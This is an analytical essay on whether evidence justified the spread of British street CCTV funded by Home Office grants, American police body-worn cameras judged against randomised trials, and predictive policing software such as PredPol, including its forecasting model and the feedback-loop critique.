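The number of schemes in the last row comes from Gill and Spriggs. Norris and colleagues give 108, which is hard to reconcile with the 680 schemes that the Home Office (2011) later reported for the whole programme.

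The 1999 programme dropped the requirement for matching money and paid up to the full cost of buying and installing a system, but not the cost of running it. Armitage (2002), in *To CCTV or not to CCTV*, a briefing for the crime reduction charity Nacro, reports Westminster council's estimate that a camera cost about £20,000 to install and £12,000 a year to run. On those figures, running costs would exceed the grant before the end of the second year.

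Street cameras multiplied during these rounds. Armitage gives estimates of three town-centre schemes in 1990, 16 in 1994 and 167 in 1997. By about 2003 Britain had more than 500 open-street systems with over 40,000 cameras. Estimates of the total number of cameras in the country, most of them private, are much less reliable. The Police Foundation (2017) found published figures ranging from 1.85 million to 5.9 million.

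### The share of the crime prevention budget

Writers on CCTV often say that it took more than three-quarters of the Home Office's crime prevention budget in the mid-1990s. Armitage gives that share for 1996 to 1998, citing a conference paper. Squires's *Evaluating CCTV* (2010) gives "almost four-fifths" for the second half of the 1990s, citing Armitage and a 2004 book by Benjamin Goold. But the Police Foundation cites Goold's book for a share of almost two-fifths.

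Ministers' answers to Parliament settle most of the disagreement. In January 1997 a Home Office minister gave the department's spending on crime prevention for 1996–97 as £22.5 million (Hansard (1997) records the answer). In July another minister put the awards for cameras in that year's competition at £17.1 million, according to Hansard (1997). The share is therefore

17.1 ÷ 22.5 = 76 per cent.

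However, the Home Office paid the awards gradually as councils built their systems, and it paid out only £9.2 million that year. By that measure the share was 41 per cent. In 1994–95, the £5 million for cameras was 27 per cent of the £18.3 million that a minister reported in Hansard (1995). So "three-quarters" is right for the money awarded in 1996–97, but not for cash spent or for the whole decade.

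Three-quarters of the budget went to cameras, but the budget was small. The £22.5 million was separate from the £7 billion the country spent on its police. Cameras displaced other crime prevention projects much more than they displaced police officers.

### How councils bid for cameras

Gill and Spriggs studied 13 of the projects funded in round two of the 1999 programme. They read the applications and interviewed the people who had designed and run the projects.

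Webster's *The Diffusion, Regulation and Governance of Closed-Circuit Television in the UK* (2004) describes the programme as a rolling fund that paid out according to need. On paper, bidders had to set crime targets, say how they would measure performance and fit the cameras into a wider strategy. Squires adds that the Home Office, in its guidance, asked them to explain plausibly how the cameras would affect the local problem.

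Many bids gave only vague aims, such as to "reduce crime and disorder". A community safety official admitted that the borough had no strategic plan showing a need for more cameras and had not identified any suitable area. A housing manager thought that better lighting and door entry systems would have been cheaper and more effective, but described the choice as "Take the money now or lose it". Ten of the 13 projects made reducing fear of crime their main objective. Bidding let councils show residents that they were acting, and a grant programme makes this kind of institutional pressure very easy to satisfy. Four councils also used their CCTV grants as the matching funds they needed to get money from other programmes.

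Cameras in one town also created demand for them in others. One council had a policy of putting CCTV in all its town centres, and another argued in its bid to expand that its existing cameras had "proven to help reduce crime". Some towns feared that their neighbours' cameras would push offenders towards them. Public Finance's *CCTV to take bigger role in crime-busting* reported an award of £975,000 for 42 cameras in three New Forest towns, to tackle crime displaced from surrounding areas that already had CCTV. If every town reasons this way, each purchase becomes a reason for another, whether or not the first cameras reduced crime.

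The crime figures in the bids were often weak. Several councils could not get figures for the exact area they wanted to cover, so they relied on the area's reputation or on police statistics for a larger area. Gill and Spriggs found that applicants gathered statistics to support the bid, and that some of these were poorly produced or even distorted. At least one project put cameras where crime was low.

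Few councils had anyone who could question a sales pitch. Only five of the 13 project managers had worked with CCTV before. Ten projects hired technical consultants but often did not check their work. One consultant ignored an instruction to investigate street lighting, which left the night-time pictures virtually useless. Councils without a consultant were more vulnerable to suppliers' sales pitches. One of them bought a state-of-the-art system of movable cameras that was almost useless for live monitoring. On another estate, a parks police inspector managed the cameras, with at most ten hours a week for the job and a contract that did not mention CCTV.

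Squires suggests that the Home Office competitions were as much about getting councils, police and businesses to work together as about cameras. This would help explain why the department cared about partnerships and matching funds, but not why the partnerships had to buy cameras.

### What the government knew while it was paying

Honess and Charman (1992), writing for the Home Office just before the boom, noted that there was surprisingly little independent research on whether CCTV was effective. The department did commission some studies. Nick Tilley's 1993 study of car parks found large falls in car crime after cameras were installed, including an 89 per cent fall in vehicle thefts in Hull. Ben Brown's study of three town centres was the main early study of cameras in such areas. *A Review of CCTV Evaluations*, by Phillips, reports Brown's finding that property crime in Newcastle fell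 more in areas with cameras than in areas without them, although the effect on vehicle theft faded. Brown found less effect on assaults and other personal crime in large cities.

The government promised more cameras before it published Brown's results. In his Budget speech on 28 November 1995, the Chancellor promised an extra 10,000 (Hansard, 1995). The Home Office published Brown's study on 29 December. By then, the second competition was already under way, according to a minister's answer (Hansard, 1996).

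Most claims of success came from the people who had installed the cameras. Phillips lists the usual faults of their evaluations, including short study periods, no comparison areas and percentages without the underlying numbers. In *Taken in by CCTV Technology*, Groombridge recalls trying to evaluate one scheme with a colleague in the early 1990s. The scheme was meant to reduce car crime and robberies of Asian women at bus stops, but its backers claimed success because it had helped with traffic management. The council's ruling group had already used claims of success in a winning election campaign. Groombridge, a former Home Office civil servant, credits the department's officials and advisers with proper caution and blames politicians and the media for the exaggeration.

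The evidence lag for street cameras depends on which study counts as sound. If the 500 or so systems of 2003 were close to the final number, Armitage's figures suggest that half of them were in place by about 1998. Brown's study came out more than two years before that, so the lag is about minus two years. But Brown studied three towns, and a council could reasonably have wanted evidence from more places. Counting the first national evaluation, by Gill and Spriggs in 2005, as the first sound study would make the lag about plus seven years.

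### The results from 13 systems

Gill and Spriggs compared recorded crime before and after the cameras arrived, usually over 12 months on each side. They had crime data for 13 systems. Seven had a suitable comparison area nearby, and the researchers compared most of the others with the surrounding police division. For each system they calculated a relative effect, which in simplified form is

relative effect = (crime after ÷ crime before, without cameras) ÷ (crime after ÷ crime before, with cameras).

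A relative effect above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, in the area with cameras than in the comparison area. In the City Outskirts system, for example, crime fell by 28 per cent, to 0.72 of its earlier level, and the relative effect was 1.38. Multiplying 0.72 by 1.38 gives 0.99, which means that crime barely changed in the comparison area.

Crime fell substantially relative to the comparison area in six of the 13 systems, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, City Outskirts and Hawkeye. The City Outskirts result has other likely explanations. Recorded crime there had jumped in the year before the cameras were installed, when new counting rules came in, and afterwards it returned to its earlier trend. The council also improved the street lighting at about the time crime fell.

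That leaves Hawkeye, a system of 600 cameras in 60 car parks at public transport stations north of London. Vehicle crime there fell by 73 per cent, far more than on the railways as a whole. It fell steadily as cameras went live in one car park after another, and the operators repaired fences and improved other security only after crime was already low. When the researchers averaged the other twelve systems, they found no overall effect, with a relative effect of 1.02 and a margin of error of 0.14 either way.

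Even Hawkeye spent much of its money where it prevented little crime. Cameras in the high-risk car parks, those with the most crime, cost about £270,000 a year and prevented an estimated 436 crimes, or about £620 per crime. Cameras in the low-risk car parks cost £287,000 and prevented an estimated 15, or about £19,000 per crime. The benefits exceeded the costs only in the high-risk car parks.

The cameras did little to reassure people. Residents who knew about them worried more about crime than those who did not. In nine of the 12 areas surveyed, fewer people were happy to have cameras after installation than before. Support still stayed above 70 per cent in all but one area, and there was no pressure to remove the cameras, so councils had little political reason to stop despite the disappointing results.

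Gill and Spriggs resisted the conclusion that CCTV had failed. They argued that recorded crime is a poor measure because cameras can reveal offences that would otherwise go unreported. They also pointed out that police used the pictures to identify suspects and obtain guilty pleas, a benefit outside their study. Both are good reasons not to write off cameras. They also argued that many systems were so badly run that the study had tested poor implementation more than the technology. That is a weaker defence of the grants, because the bidding process had produced many of those badly planned systems.

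### Where cameras reduce crime

Later reviews are more favourable to cameras than the Home Office evaluation. Brandon Welsh and David Farrington published the first large one in 2002, covering 22 studies that met a minimum standard. Cameras in car parks were associated with a 41 per cent reduction in vehicle crime, but in city centres and public housing the reduction was only about 2 per cent. Every car park scheme had also added other measures, such as better lighting, so the cameras may not account for the whole reduction.

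*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) extended the review to 76 studies from four decades. It found that cameras reduced crime by 13 per cent on average, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. Car parks again had the largest and most consistent reductions, but this time residential areas also had significant reductions. Cameras reduced crime more when staff watched the screens and when they were one of several measures. A 2020 follow-up, listed by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found the largest reductions where security personnel operated the cameras.

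The College of Policing's breakdown of the 76 studies shows that the effect varied by type of crime. Drug offences fell by 20 per cent, although only six studies measured them, and vehicle crime and property crime each fell by 14 per cent. Cameras had no significant effect on violence, which 29 studies measured, or on disorder. This pattern fits the idea that cameras deter people who plan an offence more than people who are drunk or angry. It also suggests that cameras help least with the violence and disorder typical of town centres on a Saturday night.

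The same studies found little evidence that cameras push crime into the next town. Of the 50 that looked for displacement, only six found any. The New Forest towns may have bought cameras to guard against a problem that was much rarer than they believed.

The reliability of the 13 per cent figure is open to dispute. The College of Policing considers the review by Piza and colleagues systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias, but 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluation, gives it a confidence rating of "low" in an evidence map. Newer summaries have added little independent evidence. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) still relies mainly on this review, with further information from Gill and Spriggs.

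### Why cameras spread less in Germany, Denmark and Austria

Street cameras were available throughout western Europe in the 1990s, but few countries installed many. Norris and colleagues report figures from Urbaneye, a research project that counted open-street systems in 2003 and checked how many shops, banks, stations and similar places in each capital had cameras.

| Country and capital | Open-street systems in the country | Publicly accessible premises with cameras in the capital |
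|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, London | over 500 | 40% |
| Norway, Oslo | 1 | 39% |
| Denmark, Copenhagen | none | 33% |
| Germany, Berlin | 15 | 21% |
| Austria, Vienna | none | 18% |

Shops and banks in Oslo and Copenhagen used cameras almost as much as those in London, but Norway had one street system and Denmark had none. The reason must be specific to public streets, because price, technical knowledge or a general dislike of cameras would have limited their use in shops and banks too.

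Looser law may be one reason street cameras spread so widely in Britain. Britain had no legislation specific to CCTV and no legal limits on photography in public places, and Webster notes that in the 1990s the government removed the need for planning permission in order to encourage cameras. Squires, drawing on Marianne Gras, lists Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden as countries with arguably stricter rules. France, which relaxed its law in 1995, offers a rough test. Between 1997 and 1999 more than 200 French cities received approval for cameras in high-risk places, so the old law had probably held them back. But strict rules don't prevent adoption altogether. The Netherlands got its first street cameras in 1997, and by January 2003 more than 80 of its 550 municipalities, about 15 per cent, had them. In Britain, Webster's national survey found that 78 per cent of councils had cameras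 in town or city centres by 1999.

Money explains the timing of Britain's street cameras better than law does. Councils had been free to install cameras for years, but only a handful of cities had put them in their streets before the national funding competitions began. Britain was the only European country described by Norris and colleagues that held such competitions repeatedly. However, they did not compare national budgets, so they may have left out funding in other countries.

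Local money mattered as well. A survey cited by Phillips found that 43 per cent of councils had CCTV in some public place in 1994, before the grants could have had much effect. By 1999 the share was 86 per cent. Webster estimates that councils' systems had cost £180 million to install by then, and the Home Office's £38.5 million would be about a fifth of that. The grants seem to have sped up and redirected spending that many councils were willing to contribute to, and the prospect of a grant gave them a reason to find the rest of the money.

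Public demand is the hardest explanation to test. British surveys consistently found majorities in favour of cameras, but earlier questions could change the answers. In a study by Jason Ditton that Armitage describes, 71 per cent supported CCTV when asked directly. Support rose to 91 per cent after questions that favoured cameras and fell to 56 per cent after questions that criticised them. Ministers were promoting cameras throughout this period, so the policy probably created some of the demand. Without similar surveys from Germany, Denmark and Austria, we cannot tell whether people there wanted cameras less. Public support made the British programme easy to defend, but the grants and the permissive law better explain its speed.

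## Body cameras and the trials that came after the purchase

A body-worn camera is a small video and audio recorder that a police officer clips to a uniform or wears on glasses. It faces outward, so it records the people the officer meets rather than the officer. Officers usually switch it on by hand, and many models keep a short stretch of video from before that moment. British and Australian forces were trying them in the 2000s. In the United States, a killing created political demand for the cameras, much as the Bulger murder had for street cameras in Britain. But researchers tested body cameras far sooner and more often than they had tested street cameras or CompStat, sometimes by running the rollout as an experiment.

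### Why reformers, police and prosecutors agreed

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager. No video showed the shooting, and witnesses gave conflicting accounts. Protests spread from Ferguson and grew after further deaths, including that of Freddie Gray in Baltimore police custody in 2015. *Research on body-worn cameras* (Lum, Stoltz and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the public demand for body cameras to a belief that officers would have been held accountable for earlier incidents if there had been video.

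Reformers hoped that officers who knew they were on camera would avoid unjustified force. The American Civil Liberties Union, Black Lives Matter and Campaign Zero all urged police to wear cameras, as Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock note in *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), their report on a trial in Washington DC.

Police officers had a different reason to want cameras. In most of the surveys Lum and colleagues reviewed, officers were positive or neutral about cameras once they had used them, mainly because they expected video to protect them from false or one-sided complaints. Lum and colleagues concluded that officers and citizens each seemed to believe cameras would protect them from the other. Prosecutors wanted evidence, and in a 2016 national survey they reported using most of the footage to prosecute citizens, not police.

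The same recording can expose an officer, clear one or convict a suspect, so these groups could all support the purchase without agreeing on what it was for. In 2016 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, asked departments about their reasons. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland 2018) reports that 82 per cent of agencies with cameras wanted to improve officer safety, 81 per cent to reduce or resolve complaints and 79 per cent to get better evidence. Only 34 per cent wanted to reduce the use of force. The share was 63 per cent among local departments with at least 500 officers, perhaps because big-city chiefs faced more of the protests.

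### The Rialto experiment

When Brown died, advocates of cameras could cite only one experiment. In 2012 Tony Farrar, the police chief of Rialto, California, began the first randomised trial of body cameras with Barak Ariel, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge. Over 12 months they randomly chose which of 988 shifts, worked by 54 officers, would have cameras. On those shifts officers had to wear cameras and record their encounters with the public, and on the others they could not carry them.

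Officers used force 52 per cent less on the camera shifts. But so few incidents occurred that even this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, as Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing*. Complaints did not differ significantly between the two kinds of shift either, though they were significantly lower during the trial than before it. Cameras may have caused that fall, since every officer worked both kinds of shift and could have carried the same caution from one to the other. Other changes in the department, which was small and whose chief was running the experiment, could also have caused it.

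Popular accounts were less careful. *The Effect of Police Body Cameras* (January 2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the study's abstract and presented the trial as proof that cameras sharply reduce both force and complaints. There were few other studies to quote, as the criminologist Michael White had found only five completed evaluations of body cameras by September 2013. White later warned that well-run departments would probably not see "Rialto-like declines" because they had less room to improve.

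### How quickly agencies bought cameras

National surveys show that most American police agencies adopted body cameras within about a decade. Large agencies have a separate column because they adopted cameras faster after Ferguson.

| Year | All agencies | Large agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 32% of local police departments | no separate figure |
| 2016 | 47% | 80% of local departments with 500+ officers |
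| 2020 | 62% | 100% of those serving 1 million people or more |
| 2025 | 92% of those that replied | 100% of those serving 250,000 people or more |

The first figure comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) report *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015) and the second row from Hyland. The last two rows come from *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), which cites BJS for 2020 and reports its own survey for 2025. Only 28 per cent of the agencies contacted for that survey replied, and agencies without cameras had less reason to reply, so the true figure for 2025 is probably below 92 per cent.

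These figures count agencies that own cameras, and an agency can own cameras but hardly use them. BJS counted a department in 2013 if it gave cameras to at least some officers, and in 2016 even if it was only testing them. This may explain why 32 per cent would be nearly 4,000 departments, while the Washington Post reported that "only a few dozen" had camera programmes before 2014. Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States* quotes the Post's figure. In 2016 the agencies that had cameras were using 29 for every 100 officers. Of the largest departments with cameras, 85 per cent had deployed them only partly or as a pilot.

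In the 2016 survey, about 28 per cent of all local departments had fully deployed body cameras. Among departments that already had cameras, the share was 60 per cent. This second figure has often misled readers, and both Lum and colleagues and Police Chief Magazine's *The Evidence Base for Body-Worn Cameras* give it as the share of all local departments.

A 2015 survey of large agencies by the Major Cities Chiefs and Major County Sheriffs associations is just as easy to misread. Only 19 per cent of agencies had adopted cameras, and another 77 per cent planned to, but writers often report the combined finding that 95 per cent had adopted them or intended to. As with CompStat, the plans were a good guide to later adoption, and nearly every large department had cameras within about five years.

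Federal money helped, but it paid for only a small part of this. In December 2014 President Obama announced a $75 million programme to help buy 50,000 cameras, which came to $1,500 each. Williams and colleagues put the full cost of a camera, including storage and staff time, at between $1,221 and $3,219 a year, so $1,500 would cover little more than a year at most. In September 2015 the Justice Department gave $23.2 million to 73 agencies, fewer than one in 200. Nearly a third of local departments already had some cameras before the programme existed. Britain's street cameras depended much more on central government grants. Still, cost held some American departments back. About three-quarters of agencies without cameras in 2016 gave the price of hardware or video storage as a reason.

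In April 2017 Taser, the leading manufacturer, renamed itself Axon and offered every American police officer a free camera for a year. About half of all agencies already had cameras by then, and free equipment does not seem to have driven those earlier purchases. In the 2016 survey only 16 per cent of agencies with cameras gave a reason outside the main list, and that group combined several reasons, including donated or free cameras.

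### The Washington DC trial

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department had about 3,800 officers and had decided to equip its whole patrol force with body cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the department to randomize who got them first. They sorted 2,224 officers into groups with similar backgrounds within each police district or special unit, then randomly selected officers from each group, giving cameras to 1,189 in total and leaving 1,035 without. The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any results, and two teams of statisticians analyzed the data independently.

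The districts received cameras at different times between June 2015 and May 2016, so the researchers compared officers over the first 212 days, or about seven months, in each district. The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary districts. It counted all officers in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they didn't follow the assignment. Most did follow it: officers assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

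The journal version, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, reports no significant effect on any outcome. The table gives yearly rates per 1,000 officers. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Outcome | Without cameras | Difference with cameras | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 |
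| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 1,417 | −128 | −671 to +416 |

A fall in the use of force as large as Rialto's would have meant about 420 fewer incidents, far outside the range. The trial is much less informative about small effects. Yokum and colleagues wrote that their sample was large enough to detect them, but their data are also consistent with a fall of 10 per cent, or about 80 incidents. Williams and colleagues are right to object that the range is still very wide.

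Critics most often raise the problem of contamination, in which officers without cameras change their behaviour because a colleague is wearing one. In Washington about a third of calls drew only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third a mixture, so officers without cameras had a colleague with one at roughly half of their calls. If both groups became more restrained, comparing them would hide the effect. In 2017 Yokum and colleagues thought the overlap gave this explanation some support. In the journal article they stressed that officers without cameras had often worked with none nearby. Their better evidence against contamination is that neither group's use of force or complaints changed noticeably in the 90 days after cameras arrived, whereas both groups' figures should have fallen if cameras had restrained everyone.

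Washington may also have been a poor place to look for improvement. The Justice Department had investigated its police for excessive force in the late 1990s and supervised reforms until 2008. Passers-by and street cameras already film many encounters, although the researchers found no effect at night either, when fewer people are filming. Officers also report their own use of force. An officer who knows that a video exists may report a shove he or she would once have left out, and the extra reports could hide a real decline in the use of force.

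### What thirty studies found together

*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes such reviews of social programmes. It covers 30 studies completed by September 2019, 20 of them randomised trials, and averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

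Complaints were 17 per cent lower with cameras, with a range from 1 to 30 per cent. Use of force was 7 per cent lower, but the range was from a 20 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise, and results varied widely between studies, more than chance would explain. Cameras had no clear effect on arrests, on assaults against officers or on how often people called the police. White's idea about troubled departments got only weak support. Complaints fell by 38 per cent in the five places that had recently had a scandal or an official investigation and by 10 per cent elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant.

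The fall in complaints is hard to interpret. Officers may behave better on camera, or people may drop false complaints when they learn that a video exists. In two studies, officers or supervisors also settled matters informally by showing people the footage, which could discourage fair complaints as well as unfair ones.

Lum and colleagues judged contamination likely in 24 of the 30 studies, and it would usually make cameras look less effective than they are. The effect can be large. In a Boston trial, Anthony Braga and colleagues gave cameras to some of the officers in certain police districts and to none in others. In the districts with cameras, officers who did not wear one had 38 per cent fewer complaints than officers in the districts without cameras.

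Braga and colleagues avoided much of the contamination problem in New York by assigning cameras to whole precincts. Their trial covered 3,889 officers in 40 precincts, making it larger than Washington's. Complaints fell by 21 per cent, but force rose by 2 per cent, with a range from a 26 per cent fall to a 40 per cent rise. Contamination therefore doesn't look like the main reason trials fail to find a reduction in force.

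In the New York trial, officers with cameras recorded 39 per cent more street stops, and reviewers were more likely to judge those stops illegal. The officers may have stopped more people, or they may have started reporting stops they would previously have left unrecorded. If the second explanation is right, the cameras made policing look worse in the statistics because they made the records more complete.

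### When officers record and who can watch

Some of the variation may come from how much choice departments give officers over recording. Lum and colleagues found that force was 22 per cent higher with cameras where officers had wide discretion and 16 per cent lower where they had little or none. Neither figure is statistically significant on its own, but the trend from loose rules to strict ones is. Similarly, force fell by 29 per cent in the five studies where officers mostly followed the camera instructions and rose by 20 per cent in the ten where they often did not.

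This evidence is promising, but it isn't proof. Nobody assigned the rules at random, and a department that enforces strict recording rules probably supervises its officers more closely in other ways. The reviewers also tested many possible explanations on a small number of studies, so one or two could have looked important by chance. In Washington, a clear exception to the pattern, officers had to start recording as soon as a call came in and nearly always did, but their use of force did not fall.

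A strict rule also has little effect if nobody watches the video. Each Washington officer recorded 665 videos a year, averaging 11 minutes each. That is about 120 hours of footage, far more than a sergeant with a squad to run could review. Software can search footage for incidents worth checking, but only 3 per cent of the agencies with cameras in the 2025 survey had adopted it. Most agencies had used footage in training at some point, but far fewer did so regularly.

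Access to the footage mostly favours the police. In 2016 about 60 per cent of agencies let officers view their own recordings without a formal request, and among the largest local departments the figure was 86 per cent. Only 20 per cent of agencies gave prosecutors the same direct access. An officer who watches the video before writing a report (or uses software that drafts one from the audio) may remember more accurately, but can also fit the account to what the camera recorded. Only 54 per cent of agencies with a camera policy had any rule about releasing unedited footage to the public. Sharing with prosecutors has since become routine, and by 2025 about four-fifths of agencies with cameras had a written policy on it. Such sharing helps prosecutors pursue suspects much more than it helps the public scrutinise officers.

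### The case that cameras pay for themselves

Williams and colleagues give the most favourable assessment. They added two newer studies to the Campbell data: the New York trial and Taeho Kim's analysis of 2,380 departments that adopted cameras at different times. Kim found that killings by police fell by 41 per cent after adoption, though the range runs from 2 to 76 per cent. With both studies added, the average reduction in the use of force grew to 9.6 per cent but was still not statistically significant.

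They then put a price on each effect for a population of 100,000, assuming one camera for every two officers:

- non-fatal force: 144 incidents × 9.6% × $109,000 = $1.51 million
- fatal force: 0.3 deaths × 9.6% × about $10.6 million = $0.30 million
- complaints: 31 complaints × 16.9% × $25,400 = $0.13 million

Benefits total $1.94 million a year against costs of $393,000, or about $4.95 for each dollar spent on cameras. Under other assumptions, the ratio of benefits to costs ranges from 0.95 to 26.51.

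More than three-quarters of the benefit comes from the first line, which is also the least certain. The $109,000 is an estimate of what the public would pay to prevent one aggravated assault, but many departments count handcuffing as a use of force. Applying that figure only to incidents that injure someone, about 30 a year, lowers the return to roughly $1.90. If cameras have no effect on force, the savings on complaints cover about a third of the cost.

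Williams and colleagues defend their use of an uncertain estimate. A city has to decide one way or the other, they argue, and a policy with large likely benefits may be worth buying before the evidence meets the standards of a scientific journal. That is a sensible rule for decisions. But they also write that there is a 1 in 7 chance that cameras have no effect on force, which is not what their calculation means. If cameras had no effect, an estimate this large would still turn up about one time in seven. The chance that cameras really have no effect depends on other evidence too, and both Washington and New York point towards little or none. (The research team disclosed two $5,000 travel grants from Axon, for related work in Chicago.)

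### Whether it was a mistake to buy them

By the 2015 survey, well over half of large departments had committed to cameras. Farrar and Ariel had published their first results from Rialto in 2013. If those results are generously counted as a sound evaluation, the evidence lag for large agencies is about minus two years. If a sound evaluation requires a trial on the scale of Washington's, which reported in October 2017, the lag is at least plus two years. Washington began giving cameras to the comparison officers in December 2016, ten months before the researchers released their findings.

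A police chief who bought body cameras in 2015 mainly to reduce the use of force was relying on a trial of 54 officers in one small department, and the larger trials have not confirmed that effect. The evidence that cameras reduce complaints looks stronger, although some of the drop may come from people who no longer bother to complain.

Cameras were also meant to provide evidence and transparency, and trials that count uses of force are a poor test of both. A video of a single disputed shooting can decide whether an officer goes to prison or a family learns how someone died, yet it would hardly change a department's yearly count of uses of force. Researchers have measured these benefits badly or not at all. Yokum and colleagues found no clear effect on prosecutions or convictions in Washington, but they could follow only the charges that police had first filed. Lum and colleagues found no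 study that tested whether cameras make police more accountable.

On balance, buying cameras was reasonable for a large department that wanted a record of its officers' actions. It was harder to justify for a small department with few complaints and a tight budget. The more avoidable mistake was buying cameras in the name of accountability without deciding who would review the footage and when the public could see it. A department could have written those rules in 2015 without waiting for a trial.

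## Vendor claims and the rise and retreat of predictive policing

Predictive policing software scores places or people by their estimated risk of future crime, so that police can focus on them before a crime happens. The idea gained ground in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, who had introduced CompStat in New York, was running the Los Angeles police. An early randomised trial of the software, unlike the one of body cameras in Rialto, found no clear benefit, but agencies continued to buy the software.

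### From past crimes to a patrol map

The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method. The software divides a police division into squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block. Early each morning it takes the past 365 days of reported crimes and gives each square a score with two parts. Squares with many crimes over the year get a high background rate. Each recent crime then adds a temporary increase, because one burglary often leads to another nearby within days. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. In simplified form,

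expected crimes per day in a square = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

Here μ is the background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω measures how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, or between three and four a year, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03. A week later the increase has halved and the rate is about 0.02.

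The software then ranks the squares and marks the top 20 on a map for each shift. A commander prints the map, and officers visit the marked squares when they have time. In Los Angeles, officers were told to "get in the box" and use their discretion once there.

Other systems use different inputs. HunchLab, from the Philadelphia company Azavea, could also use housing density, household income and the distance to schools and bus stops. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, starts from features that tend to attract crime, such as liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a place where police have not yet recorded any crime.

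These forecasts change little from day to day. In one Los Angeles division, 97 per cent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62 per cent were still there a month later. Much of what the software does is therefore close to hot-spot policing, which police can do with an ordinary crime map.

A person-based list ranks people instead of map squares. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored residents from 0 to 500 on their estimated likelihood of being the attacker or the victim in a shooting. Combining the two risks makes some sense, since the same people often face both, but it leaves the police unsure whether to protect someone or investigate them. A wrong score can also bring officers to the same person's door repeatedly, whereas a patrol sent to the wrong block may waste an hour.

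### How patrols can produce the records that justify them

Critics often argue that predictive policing can confirm its own forecasts. For example, two neighbourhoods, A and B, might have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have recorded 60 drug offences in A and 40 in B because they have patrolled A more heavily. The software ranks A first, so each month the department sends eight of its ten patrols to A and two to B. Each patrol finds five offences.

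| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After one month | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| After two months | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After three months | 180 | 70 | 72% |

A's share of the records keeps rising towards 80 per cent, its share of the patrols, although dealing is equally common in both places. The share grows because the department allocates patrols by ranking the two places. If it had divided patrols in proportion to the records, 60 to 40, the new records would have split the same way, and the original bias would have persisted without growing.

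*What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an overview by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a well-known simulation. Researchers fed records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, into an algorithm like PredPol's. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in mainly Black neighbourhoods, because police had made their past arrests there.

The loop depends on officers finding the offences themselves, but victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, wherever officers patrol. If A and B each had 50 burglaries a month and residents reported them all, each neighbourhood would add 50 records a month and A's share would drift back towards half. Patrols that deterred burglars in A would lower its share further. PredPol's founders used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in the Los Angeles trial, so the Oakland simulation is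 a poor guide to the version tested there. The loop also can't start if officers ignore the map.

But victims' reports are also biased. Americans report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police, and a federal study in 2012 found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. Software that relies on these reports can send too many patrols to poorer areas even without a feedback loop. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and Gizmodo examined PredPol's predictions for 38 jurisdictions and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

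There is less evidence that the loop operated in practice. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the predictions with arrests in 11 of those jurisdictions and found that arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. If the predictions had been drawing in officers who then made more arrests, the rates should have differed.

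### The 2011 survey

In March 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an association of police leaders, asked agencies about new technology. According to its report, *How Are Innovations in Technology Transforming Policing?* (2012), 70 per cent already used predictive policing and 90 per cent planned to increase their use within five years. Schuck (2017), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Surveillance Cameras in Law Enforcement*, gives the second figure as "almost 90%" and applies it to technologies "related to predictive policing".

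Both figures call for caution. PERF gives the number of replies only as "more than 70", mostly from large agencies with an average of 949 officers. It counts 69 agencies as users, which would be 70 per cent only if nearly 100 had replied. The charitable foundation of Motorola Solutions, a supplier of police equipment, paid for the publication. Most importantly, PERF defined predictive policing as "the advanced use of information/technology to predict and prevent crime". When agencies explained what they meant by the term, the most common answer, from 24 of them, was crime-mapping software.

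Whether the forecast came true depends on that definition. It looks about right under PERF's broad definition, since 81 per cent of large agencies in Strom's 2014 survey had used crime mapping in the previous two years. But only 47 per cent of large agencies, and 10 per cent of all agencies, had used data-mining tools, and software that ranks map squares was probably rarer still. R Street Institute calls PredPol the most widely used product in the country, yet the reporters found predictions for only 38 jurisdictions on its server. Even if those were only a fraction of PredPol's customers, and its rivals had several times as many customers as PredPol, the total would be a small share of the country's nearly 16,000 police agencies.

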